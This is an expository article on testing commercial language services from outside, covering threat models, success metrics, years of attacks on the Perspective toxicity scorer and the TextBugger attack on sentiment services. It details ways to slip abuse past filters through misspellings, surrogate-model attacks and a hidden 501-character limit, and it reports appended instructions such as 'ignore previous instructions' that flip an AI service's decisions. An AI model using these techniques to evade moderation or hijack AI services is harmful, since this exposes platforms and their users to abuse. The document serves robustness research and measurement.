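# Testing the robustness of commercial language services from outside

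## What testing a language service from outside involves

A commercial language service takes in text and returns a translation, a score, a label or a ranked list. The company that sells it keeps and runs the model on its own machines. Customers reach it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests and receiving replies over the internet, and usually pay by the request or by the amount of text. Robustness is how well the service keeps giving right answers when the wording of the input makes errors likely, whether by accident or by design. Testing robustness from outside means sending the service texts built to make it fail, with no more access than a paying customer has, and judging the replies.

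The target service is the system under test. The tester has black-box access to it, meaning they can send queries but cannot see the training data, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the gradients (calculations of how the output would change if the input changed slightly). An adversarial input is a text the tester has chosen or altered to make the service give a wrong output. A perturbation is the change that turns an ordinary text into an adversarial input.

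Most of this vocabulary comes from security research, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard version of it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues distinguish black-box attacks from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, and place gray-box attacks in between. They call any attempt to mislead a finished model through its input an evasion attack. Their glossary reserves "adversarial example" for a modified sample. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a wider definition that covers any input an adversary designed to cause a mistake. The wider definition suits language services better, because a tester can also write a text from scratch.

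### From raw text to reply

Suppose a restaurant-review site pays for a service that scores how positive a review is. A guest writes, "The soup was cold and the waiter never came back." The site's software sends this sentence to the service, which returns 0.04, the estimated probability that the review is positive, so the site files the review under complaints.

Several programs process a sentence between the tester's request and the service's reply. Preprocessing code typically converts the characters to one standard encoding, strips formatting, cuts off anything beyond a length limit and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The model computes a probability from these numbers. Further code may round the probability, or compare it with a threshold and return only a label such as "negative".

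Any of these steps can produce a wrong answer. If the guest misspells "cold", the splitting step may break the word into fragments that rarely occurred in training. If the complaint comes at the end of a very long review, the length limit may remove it before the model runs. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tested fact-checking systems in which one stage retrieves evidence and a later stage compares the claim with it. A wrong verdict could arise at either stage, and the reply did not show which. An outside test therefore finds failures of the whole service, and further evidence is needed to show that the model caused a particular failure.

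### The threat model

Every test rests on a set of assumptions about what the tester wants and may do, which security researchers call a threat model. For a language service, the threat model specifies what counts as success, what the service reveals, how many queries the tester may send, what data and models the tester already has, and which changes to the text are allowed.

A tester may aim for any error (an untargeted attack) or for one particular error (a targeted attack). The two goals are the same on a scorer with two labels, since only one wrong answer exists. They differ on a scorer that gives one to five stars, where the soup review, rightly one star, might get two stars when the tester wanted five. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both goals on Jev, a service from the company TypeSafe that takes a text, a question and a fixed set of answers and returns a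 probability for each answer. The testers appended to the text an instruction to pick a particular wrong answer, in four wordings. At least one wording produced a wrong decision in 46.3% of the cases that Jev had first decided correctly, and at least one produced the requested wrong decision in 41.9%. Filters for spam, insults or pirated video add a one-sided goal, the missed detection, where the tester wants forbidden material to pass and has no interest in the opposite mistake.

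Services vary widely in what they return. With score output, the reply includes the service's confidence as a number, while label-only output gives just the final answer. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks in these two settings score-based and decision-based. Translators return text, and search services return a ranking. A score lets the tester measure progress. If replacing "cold" with "chilly" raises the soup review's score from 0.04 to 0.11, the tester can see that the change helped, although the label is still "negative".

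More feedback does not always help an attacker. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and ran some of them under equal conditions. When attackers could make up to 100,000 queries and see only the top answer and its score, an attack that used only the label mostly beat the two attacks designed to use the score. Hiding scores may therefore protect a service less than its owner expects, at least when attackers can make many queries.

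The query budget is the number of requests the tester may send. A fair count includes requests used to train the tester's own model and to confirm results by repeating them. Prices, rate limits and the risk that the provider will notice all keep budgets down. Bethany and colleagues allowed themselves ten queries per claim, each answered only with true or false. They had a language model rewrite whole sentences and still reported success rates of 19.95 to 40.34% on modern fact-checking systems. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) used up to 2,000 queries on a single text. For an email, this took about two minutes and cost about ten cents. Some testers cannot send any queries before the final attempt, for example when a text reaches the service only through somebody else's application.

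The tester's own resources matter most when the tester wants to build a stand-in for the service. Suya and colleagues sort these resources by how closely the tester's data resemble the data behind the target, whether there are enough data to train a decent model, and whether ready-made models for the task exist. Someone testing the review scorer is well placed on all these counts, because there are millions of public reviews and anybody can download a sentiment model. Such a tester has plenty of data that only partly match the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this situation perhaps the most relevant in practice, yet they found little work on it.

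That leaves the permitted changes. Gilmer and colleagues describe five levels of freedom:

- The change must be indistinguishable from the original to a human.
- The change may be visible, but the content must survive.
- The tester may write any input that would pass as genuine.
- The tester may write any input that carries a required content, such as a working piece of malware.
- Anything goes.

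How much alteration a test should allow depends on the situation it models. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright detector. Viewers will tolerate cropping and other obvious alterations as long as they can follow the fight, so a test that allowed only invisible changes would understate the danger.

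Text adds a difficulty because a reader can nearly always see a changed word. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020) therefore defines a successful attack by four linguistic limits: the altered text must keep the original meaning, stay grammatical, overlap enough with the original, and not look suspicious to a reader. In the soup review, replacing "cold" with "chilly" meets all four reasonably well. Deleting "never" does not, because the waiter now came back and a higher score would be partly deserved. Morris and colleagues checked two leading synonym-based attacks and found that the altered texts often changed the meaning, broke the grammar or looked suspicious. Some published "failures" of language models were therefore the result of invalid edits.

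### Three routes to an adversarial input

After settling these questions, a tester can make adversarial inputs by applying fixed edits, by searching with repeated queries, or by searching on a stand-in model and trying the result on the target service. The examples below apply each method to the soup review, using invented scores and an imaginary service that labels a review positive when its score exceeds 0.5.

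A fixed edit is a change that the tester decides on before seeing any reply. The rule might be to swap two inner letters of the longest word, which gives "The soup was cold and the watier never came back." Making the edit takes no queries, and checking it takes only one. If the score moves from 0.04 to 0.07 and the label stays "negative", the attempt has failed. Every service in a comparison can receive the same fixed edits, but they make a weak test because they aren't adapted to the particular service.

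In a search by repeated queries, the tester uses the replies to choose what to try next. The tester first deletes each of the ten words in turn and notes which deletion moves the score most. If that word is "cold", the tester tries replacements for it, keeps the best ("lukewarm", 0.31), and goes on to the next most influential words. After sixty queries the text reads "The soup was lukewarm and the waiter did not return", the score is 0.56, and the service labels the complaint positive. If the service returns only labels, this procedure gives no guidance, because every reply is "negative" until the label flips. Attacks on image classifiers that return only labels usually start with an input that already gets the wrong label and bring it as close to the original as possible while keeping that label.

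Liu and colleagues ran a more elaborate search on Jev. They appended a short string of words to each text and banned words that named the subject of the question, so that the right answer could not change. In every round, their program kept the 16 best strings so far, made 64 new ones by inserting, deleting, swapping and replacing words, and ranked them all by the probability that Jev gave to the wrong answer. The search was as fast as the service itself because no language model wrote the candidates.

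The remaining approach is to search for failures in a surrogate model, which the tester controls and uses in place of the target. The surrogate may be a public sentiment model, or the tester may send several thousand reviews to the scorer and train a new model on the reviews and the scorer's outputs. A surrogate trained on the target's outputs is called an imitation model. The tester can inspect the surrogate's internals, compute gradients and run as many trials as the hardware allows. If a rewording of the soup review makes the surrogate fail, the tester sends it to the real scorer once. If the scorer also fails, the adversarial input has transferred.

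Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed how few queries this can take. They asked the target to label 100 images of handwritten digits and trained a first surrogate on the results. They then shifted each image slightly in a direction to which the surrogate was sensitive, had the target label the shifted images, and trained again. Each round doubled the collection, so three rounds brought it to 800 labelled images. A classifier hosted by Amazon then mislabelled 96.19% of the perturbed digits made on the surrogate, and one hosted by Google mislabelled 88.94%. The attack used only labels, although Amazon's service also offered confidence values. The demonstration was otherwise easy, because the task was simple and the team had itself uploaded the training images to the services. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses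 for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, later used the same approach against commercial translators, which return only text.

Perturbations transfer between models because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between right and wrong answers, and transfer weakens as the models differ. Lan and colleagues built their text perturbations using Jev's scores and then replayed them on five other models. At least one perturbation succeeded on 69.7% of the texts that Jev had first judged correctly, compared with 38.9% to 51.9% on the other models. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same design, searching only on one pinned version of Jev and sending the finished variants once to each other model. Both studies fitted their inputs to Jev, the commercial service, and not to the other models, so a lower success rate on those models does not by itself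 show that they are more robust.

Testers can also combine these routes. They can use a surrogate to find a promising starting point, then improve it with a few queries to the target. They can also reuse the result of a search as a fixed edit. Liu and colleagues searched for one string per dataset, using ten training texts each time, and the resulting strings flipped 114 of 264 texts (43%) that were not used in the search.

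### Counting the failures

Suppose the scorer correctly labels 90 of 100 unaltered reviews. The tester attacks those 90 in two ways, separately: by querying the scorer repeatedly and by using a surrogate. The query attack makes the scorer mislabel 36 reviews. The surrogate attack makes the surrogate mislabel 60, and the scorer also mislabels 24 of those 60 altered reviews.

| Measure | Search by queries | Search on a surrogate |
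|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 36 of 90 = 40% | 24 of 90 = 27% |
| Accuracy under attack | 54 of 100 = 54% | 66 of 100 = 66% |
| Transfer rate | does not apply | 24 of 60 = 40% |

Attack success rate is the share of attempted goals that the attack reached. Here the attempts are the 90 reviews that the scorer originally got right, and Lan and colleagues define the denominator the same way. Dividing the 36 successes by all 100 reviews would give 36% instead of 40%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the service still gets right afterwards, so the ten original mistakes count against it. Transfer rate is the share, among inputs that fool the surrogate, that also fool the target. The two 40% figures in the table have different denominators and measure different things.

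Published figures need the same care. The 96.19% that Papernot and colleagues report for Amazon is the share of all 10,000 perturbed images that its classifier got wrong, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. It includes images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway, since its accuracy on clean images was 92.17%. In the terms above, the figure corresponds to an accuracy under attack of 3.81%, not to a transfer rate or an attack success rate on inputs first classified correctly.

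A tester who makes several variants of each text also has to choose between a per-text and a per-attempt success rate. Lan and colleagues define the per-text rate as the share of texts for which at least one variant causes a wrong decision, and the per-attempt rate as the share of all variants that cause one. If the tester sends five variants of each of the 90 reviews, and 54 of the 450 variants succeed, spread over 36 reviews, the per-text rate is 40% and the per-attempt rate is 12%.

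All these counts depend on a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The obvious rule for the scorer counts any change of label as a success, even when the edit changed the text's meaning. If a careful reader rejects 9 of the 36 successes for that reason, the attack success rate falls from 40% to 30%. The drop can be larger in real tests. Lan and colleagues had two language models answer each perturbed text without seeing the reference answer, and counted a success only if both still gave that answer. The rate on Jev dropped from 69.7% to 36.6%. Translation attacks are harder to judge because a sentence has many acceptable translations. Researchers often use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap in words between a translation and a reference text, which can miss a single wrong word that reverses the meaning.

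### Finding a failure and proving there is none

One wrong reply shows that a service can fail, provided that the judge is right and the failure repeats. Identical requests to Jev returned slightly different probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on attacked emails, so a borderline text can cross the threshold by chance. Liu and colleagues sent each apparently successful attack three more times and accepted it only if at least two of the three replies were also wrong.

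Correct replies can't prove that a service is robust, however many there are. If each of the ten words in the soup review has ten possible substitutes, the sentence has 11^10 versions, or about 26 billion, not counting those with added words or moved commas. A tester limited to 2,000 queries can check less than a ten-millionth of them.

The work on Jev shows that a test that finds no failures can be misleading. Liu and colleagues first tried fixed instructions of the "ignore previous instructions" type on emails, and no correct decision changed in 10,240 paired tests. If those tests are treated as independent, the true failure rate is very probably below 0.03%, but only for such instructions on such emails. The team then used queries to search for failures on nine other datasets, where fixed instructions had also changed nothing, and flipped 58 of 180 confident, correct answers (32%). Most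 of the flips came after the first 1,000 queries, and the count was still rising when the search reached its limit of 2,000, so 32% is a lower bound on what a longer search would achieve.

Even the finding about fixed instructions did not hold across studies. In the same month, Lan and colleagues changed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions by appending similar instructions. The two teams used different tasks and wordings, and Liu and colleagues attacked only Jev's high-confidence answers. Neither study establishes which difference mattered. A reader who saw only the first result could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the service was immune to such instructions in general.

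If the judge is sound, an attack success rate sets a lower limit on a service's vulnerability to the permitted changes, and accuracy under attack sets an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. A better search can only raise the first and lower the second. Establishing a maximum vulnerability or a minimum worst-case accuracy would take a proof, and Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give. Formal verification of neural networks exists, but it is resource-intensive, hard to scale to large models, and requires the weights, which an outside tester lacks. They also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. They still recommend adversarial testing before release, because each route it closes makes an attack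 harder.

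## The Perspective toxicity scorer from 2017 to 2026

Perspective scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem to readers. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched the service in 2017 to help websites moderate their discussions, and will shut it down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw never charged for it, but testers had the same black-box access as they would to a paid service. Researchers began attacking it soon after the launch and kept studying it for almost ten years, while Jigsaw repeatedly changed the model behind it. The case therefore gives a good idea of how long the results of outside tests stay true.

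### What the service returned

Perspective scores a comment from 0 to 1 on each of several attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity. Most researchers used the toxicity attribute. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the developers built the first version by collecting millions of comments from publishers, having panels of ten people rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and training a model on the ratings.

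Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score expresses the model's confidence that a comment is toxic. It does not measure how severe the comment is, how common such comments are or how much people would agree about it. The score also assumes that half of all comments are toxic, which is far from true on an ordinary website. Because Perspective returned a score rather than a verdict, each website had to choose a threshold above which it would act, and researchers had to choose one before they could count a successful attack. Two of the main studies used thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5.

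The New York Times planned to run all its comments through Perspective and have it flag the abusive ones for human moderators. Wikipedia used it to study its editors' discussion pages, and Reddit and various news sites used it for moderation. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that developers had also begun to use it on generative models, a use Jigsaw did not have in mind in 2017. A scoring error could let abuse past the moderators if the score was too low, or hold back a harmless comment if it was too high.

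### Nine altered phrases

Perspective's website had a page where anybody could type in a phrase and see its toxicity score as a percentage. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues used it to test nine of the site's own sample phrases, which dealt with climate change, Brexit and the US election. They altered the insulting words by putting dots or spaces between letters, doubling a letter or swapping two. Separately, they added "not" to the original phrases to take back the insults. Three of the phrases gave these scores:

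| Sample phrase | Original | Insult altered | "Not" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" | 86% | 2% | 74% |
| "If you think differently you're an idiot" (end of a longer phrase) | 84% | 20% | 73% |

All nine phrases originally scored between 79 and 91%. They scored 2 to 20% with the insults altered, and still scored 65 to 84% with "not" added. A model that depends heavily on particular words would make both mistakes. It would give "stuipd" a low score because the misspelling doesn't match a word it was trained to treat as toxic, and "not stupid" a high score because "stupid" does. The testers could not confirm this cause from outside.

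Misspelling a word did not always lower a phrase's toxicity score. Perspective gave most random or misspelled words a score of 34%, and it did fairly well on phrases whose insults the testers had changed at random. An attacker would therefore have to try different edits until one worked. That edit was then likely to lower the score of other phrases containing the same word, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of working misspellings instead of searching again for each phrase.

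This evidence proves that the failures existed, but not how common they were. Hosseini and colleagues picked the edits by hand and showed nine successes without counting failed attempts or queries, so an attack success rate can't be calculated from their tables. The phrases came from Jigsaw, which strengthens the evidence because the testers could not have written unusually weak ones to suit their purpose.

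Perspective also gave high scores to harmless text that nobody had altered to fool it. Fortune (2017) reported that the technology site Engadget had typed in "I am a gay black woman" and received a score of 87%. Jigsaw published similar errors itself and, as Hartmann and colleagues note, ran a public competition on the problem. To attribute a false alarm to a particular edit, a tester first has to know how often similar harmless comments score high without it.

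Checking spelling before scoring comments could catch many of the altered insults, but Hosseini and colleagues expected it to cause more false alarms. They also suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the filter, which would limit how many queries an attacker could make. More than a year later, another team still fooled Perspective with typos, changed spacing and added innocuous words, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI to detect toxic comments can be easily fooled with ‘love’* (2018).

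### An attack learned on a surrogate

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, replaced the hand-picked edits with an automatic attack and measured how often it worked. They first trained a surrogate model on 160,000 human-labeled comments from Wikipedia discussions, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, had released. The surrogate was about as good as the top entries in Alphabet's public competition on the same data. Given a random toxic comment and a random harmless one, it scored the toxic one higher about 96.5% of the time. Its training did not use Perspective's outputs, so it was not an imitation model.

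Because they controlled the surrogate, the team could attack it with HotFlip, an existing white-box method that changes one character at a time. HotFlip uses the model's loss, L, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. The model receives a sentence as a table with a row for each position and a column for each possible character. Every row has a 1 in the column of the character that stands there and a 0 in all the others. Replacing character a at position i with character b changes two entries in row i, and the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

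change in L ≈ ∂L/∂x(i,b) − ∂L/∂x(i,a)

Here x(i,b) is the table entry for character b at position i. The first term estimates the effect of switching b on, and the second removes the contribution of a. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible replacement in the sentence. HotFlip makes the replacements with the highest estimates and repeats the procedure, keeping several promising sequences of changes. The estimate is based on a linear approximation of the loss, so the replacement with the highest estimate is sometimes not the most damaging.

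HotFlip has to start over with every sentence, and each step takes several passes through the model. Gil and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce its choices. They ran HotFlip on each of 13,815 toxic comments until the surrogate's toxicity estimate fell below 0.15. For each step, they recorded the sentence before the change, the position of the change and the new character. After training on tens of thousands of these records, the network could propose a position and a new character for sentences outside its training data without using gradients.

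The network was much faster than HotFlip but needed more changes per sentence. On the surrogate, its best version needed about 5.1 changes to reverse the prediction. Two ordinary settings of HotFlip needed 4.5 and 4.6 changes but took 39 and 19 times as long per attack. A more exhaustive HotFlip search needed only 3.2 changes but took 108 times as long. The choice of character mattered a lot, since random replacements needed 56 changes.

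To test Perspective, the team drew 136 toxic comments at random from data they had kept out of training. The network altered each comment until the surrogate's estimate fell below 0.5, which took five changes on average. Perspective's average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67. The team counted a comment as toxic above 0.7, non-toxic below 0.3 and uncertain in between, and 42% of the comments moved from toxic to one of the other two categories. In one published example, from a slightly different version of the network, changing two letters in the word "sucks" lowered the score of a complaint about an article from 0.93 to 0.22.

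Since every altered comment had already fooled the surrogate, the 42% is close to a transfer rate as defined earlier. It includes comments that only became "uncertain", so it overstates the share of abuse that Perspective declared harmless. A website with a threshold of 0.5 would still have caught any that scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The denominator is also slightly uncertain, because the team chose the comments by their human labels, and at least one of the toxic comments they published scored only 0.69 before any change. With 136 comments, chance alone could move the result by about eight percentage points either way.

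The team also checked whether people still recognised the abuse by showing five annotators 150 sentences, a mix of original toxic, altered toxic and harmless ones. No annotator saw both versions of the same sentence. The annotators judged 89.8% of the original toxic sentences and 87.6% of the altered ones toxic, so the changes hardly affected the meaning for a human reader.

The check has two weaknesses. The annotators judged sentences altered by a different version of the network than the one used on Perspective. That version made more changes per sentence on the surrogate, 8.6 on average, which if anything should have made its sentences harder to read. More importantly, the annotators did not judge the roughly 57 comments that fooled Perspective. If these were the most garbled of the 136, people might have found them less clearly toxic than the average suggests.

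The study also does not show that the learned network was more effective against Perspective than HotFlip, since only the network's sentences were sent to Perspective. The network's greater speed saved the tester computing time but would not have reduced the number of queries, because either method needs one request per finished sentence. The attack chose its changes without using Perspective's replies, so a tester who had used them to continue the search could only have raised the 42%.

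### A target that kept changing

We can't infer from either attack how Perspective would have handled the same texts a few years later. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a new model that processes text as bytes, the units computers use to store characters. Unlike the models discussed earlier, it has no fixed vocabulary of tokens, so a misspelling cannot break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

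The developers tested this advantage by randomly replacing up to half of the letters in English comments with symbols that people can still read, such as "@" for "a". All the models became less accurate as more letters were replaced, but the new model beat the old Perspective and two other models whenever there were any replacements. The test gives only limited evidence of robustness because the replacements were random. In 2017 the old service had already coped fairly well with random changes but failed on deliberately chosen ones, and HotFlip is designed to choose the changes that do the most damage. The test also used a smaller version of the model than the one Jigsaw put into service.

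On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw launched the larger version for ten new languages. English and the other existing languages kept their old models at first, although Jigsaw planned to move them over. An outsider could not tell from a score which model had produced it, because Perspective offered no version number and no way to call an earlier version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce all of them.

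*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of these silent changes. The team used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence beginnings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them with toxic text. Its creators had scored the set with Perspective before September 2020. In February 2023 the team scored the same texts with Perspective again.

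At a threshold of 0.5, rescoring moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The shift was strongest at the top of the scale. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored at least 0.75, only 5,228 still did after rescoring.

Many of the changes look like corrections. The harmless question "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 in the original data to 0.02, while a sentence with a variant spelling of a common profanity rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The attacks of 2017 and 2019 produced this second kind of text, which the old model had missed and the newer one caught. This one example is a reason not to assume that the old attacks would still have worked in 2023, though it does not show how many would have.

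Rescoring also changed comparisons between other systems. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had used Perspective to measure how often each of 37 models produced toxic text. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs. The toxicity figures of 13 models changed, which produced 24 changes in the ranking and moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place. Recently added models kept their figures, but some older ones had been scored with an earlier version of Perspective.

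Perspective's scores sometimes changed within a few months. A method for making language models less toxic had a published score of 33.2% on a measure of its worst outputs. When researchers rescored the same outputs a few months after publication, the figure was 23.6%, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. Scores for different methods changed by different amounts, so nobody could correct old results by subtracting a constant.

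The same drift can change an attack's success rate even if the attack stays the same. Suppose the toxicity threshold is 0.7 and an edit lowers a comment's score from 0.90 to 0.75, so the edit fails. If an update lowers all scores by 0.1, the same edit takes the comment from 0.80 to 0.65 and succeeds. Another comment, which went from 0.78 to 0.60, counted as a success before the update. Its unedited version now scores only 0.68, so it no longer belongs in the test. The measured rate can therefore rise or fall even though each edit lowers the score by as much as before. A later tester who resends old adversarial inputs can see how the current version scores them but cannot check how the earlier one did, so a reported success rate needs the date of the test.

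### The first 501 characters

*Hacker's Paradise* (Talas and Hutchings, 2023), a study of the music that members of a cybercrime forum shared, revealed a further problem by accident. The researchers used Perspective to score 1,888 posts containing lyrics, then read 120 posts with scores below 0.75 to see what the service had missed. One post full of swearing had scored only 0.18. It opened with a few mild lines of opinion before the lyrics, and when the researchers removed these lines the score rose to 0.63.

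To find the reason, they put harmless filler text of different lengths in front of each sample post. The scores fell as the filler grew longer, and once it reached 501 characters, every post received the same score as the filler alone. Even with 501 blank spaces as the filler, every post scored 0.14. Perspective was evidently scoring only the first 501 characters.

The public documentation did not mention such a limit. It allowed requests of up to 20 kilobytes, many times longer than 501 characters, and the service returned an error only above that size. The replies also described each score as covering the entire text, which concealed the cut. Talas and Hutchings reported the behaviour to the Perspective team as a bug. In 2026 Hartmann and colleagues still listed the limit among the documentation's omissions.

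An attacker who knew about the limit would not need misspellings, gradients or a surrogate. The limit also makes other tests harder to interpret. If a tester alters a word beyond the 501st character, the score cannot change, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model is robust to the edit. If a tester adds friendly sentences at the start of a long comment and the score drops, the added sentences may have affected the model's output, or the abuse may have moved past the limit. Fewer than a quarter of the sampled forum posts were shorter than 501 characters, so most had received a score for only their opening part.

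### What survives the shutdown

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for higher quotas in February 2026, so newcomers could not test the service in its final months. It attributed the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and a change in its own mission. It offered no help with moving to a replacement.

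Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for research that used or studied Perspective and found 241 papers. Of these, 83 used Perspective mainly as a baseline for evaluating toxicity or hate-speech detectors. Another 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques. In the 140 papers, the scorer's errors could cause errors in findings about other subjects. A study of long posts, for example, might have measured only their openings.

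To preserve some of this evidence, the same team sent 77 public datasets to Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and obtained scores for 5.9 million texts. For each text, the archive contains six scores, an identifier that leads back to the original dataset, and the time of the request, which has to be used in place of the missing version number. The archive omits the texts, so researchers have to get them from the original sources, where some social media posts may no longer be available.

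Researchers can still compare the saved scores with human labels, try different thresholds, or look for groups of speakers whose comments score too high. They can also run a new detector on the same texts and see where its results differ from Perspective's. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so its scores from 2020 and 2023 can now be compared with scores from 2026. If a dataset already contains misspelled or disguised abuse, the archive also shows how the last version of Perspective scored it.

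An adaptive attack searches by repeated queries, so it needs the live service. Suppose the archive contains the score of an insulting comment. A tester wants to know how swapping two letters affects the score and, if the score falls a little, how a second change would affect it. The archive has no scores for these altered comments because they didn't exist when the team collected the data, and the tester can't use the service to score them after the shutdown. Even a fixed edit has no recorded score if nobody tested it in time.

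The archive does allow one part of a surrogate attack. A researcher who retrieves the texts could train an imitation model on millions of Perspective's scores and search it for failures. The *White-to-Black* team tried its 136 comments on the real service, but after the shutdown a researcher could no longer do this to check whether a failure was unique to the imitation. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language. If Jigsaw does so, testers could resume their work on the released versions with access to the gradients, which they never had while the service was running.

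## Ten sentiment services under one word-editing attack

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, ran one attack on many services at about the same time, whereas the research on Perspective followed one service over many years. Ten of their targets judged sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), and five detected toxic comments. The attack, also called TextBugger, edits a few words of a text and uses the service's scores to decide which words to edit and how. It finds the most influential words by deleting words and checking how the scores change, as in the search on the soup review. Attacks published in 2026 still use this method.

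### How the search works

TextBugger needs score output. It first sends each sentence of the text to the service separately, because most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few carry the opinion. It sets aside any sentence whose label differs from that of the whole text and sorts the rest by the service's confidence. Within the top sentence, it then measures the importance of each word:

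importance of word w = F(text) − F(text without w)

Here F is the service's confidence in the correct label. Starting with the most important word, the program tries up to five edits:

- Insert a space, but only in words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones.
- Delete a letter other than the first or last.
- Swap two neighbouring inner letters, but only in words of more than four letters.
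- Replace a letter with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard, such as "0" for "o".
- Replace the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a vector space, where words that occur in similar contexts lie close together.

The program keeps the edit that lowers F most and moves on to the next word. It succeeds when the label changes and fails if the text becomes too different from the original. It measures similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). The similarity of the original's vector p and the altered text's vector q is the cosine of the angle between them, (p · q) / (|p| |q|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Li and colleagues required the similarity to stay above 0.8.

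Suppose an imaginary service labels a text negative when its score exceeds 0.5, and gives 0.91 to this review: "We saw it on Sunday. The plot was awful and the jokes fell flat. The lead actor was good." On its own, the sentence about the actor scores 0.12, so the program sets it aside. The sentence about the plot scores 0.97 and the one about Sunday 0.52, so the program starts with the plot. Deleting "awful" lowers the score of the review from 0.91 to 0.63, an importance of 0.28. Deleting "flat" lowers it to 0.79, an importance of 0.12, and the other seven words matter less. The program edits "awful", keeps the best result, and then edits "flat":

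| Edit | "awful" becomes | Score | "flat" becomes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | aw ful | 0.68 | fl at | 0.46 |
| Delete a letter | awul | 0.71 | flt | 0.53 |
| Swap letters | afwul | 0.70 | (too short) | |
| Use a look-alike | awfu1 | 0.64 | f1at | 0.51 |
| Use a similar word | terrible | 0.93 | level | 0.55 |

With "awfu1" and "fl at", the score is 0.46 and the service labels the review positive. If the similarity is 0.88, the attack has succeeded. It took 22 queries: one for the review, three for its sentences, nine for the deletions and nine for the edits.

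### Results on film reviews

Li and colleagues took their main test texts from IMDB, a public collection of 50,000 film reviews that average 216 words. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Target | Original accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Seconds per text | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mashape | 88.0% | 65.7% | 6.1% | 117.13 | 30.2% |
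| Google | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 33.47 | 25.5% |
| fastText | 86.7% | 85.4% | 5.0% | 0.03 | 12.7% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 90.0% | 1.4% | 44.96 | 7.0% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 92.0% | 2.2% | 129.02 | 5.1% |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 94.3% | 4.1% | 134.03 | 4.9% |
| IBM | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 99.28 | 2.6% |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 97.2% | 8.9% | 59.42 | 2.3% |
| Microsoft | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 23.01 | 0% |
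| Amazon | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 4.61 | 0% |

Li and colleagues do not state the denominator of the success rate, and the calculation depends on it. They may have attacked only reviews that the service first got right, which is the usual convention, or they may have counted reviews that were wrong from the start as successes. They can't have counted only changes from right to wrong and divided by all reviews. Amazon got 75.3% of the reviews right to begin with, so its rate could not then have reached 100%.

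Another of the team's experiments suggests that they followed the usual convention of excluding texts the service already got wrong. They used their own models to generate altered texts, then sent these to the services without any further search. One batch of short reviews fooled Microsoft only 17.7% of the time, although Microsoft misjudged 32.5% of unaltered texts from the same collection. The first rate would probably have been higher if it had included texts that Microsoft misjudged before they were altered.

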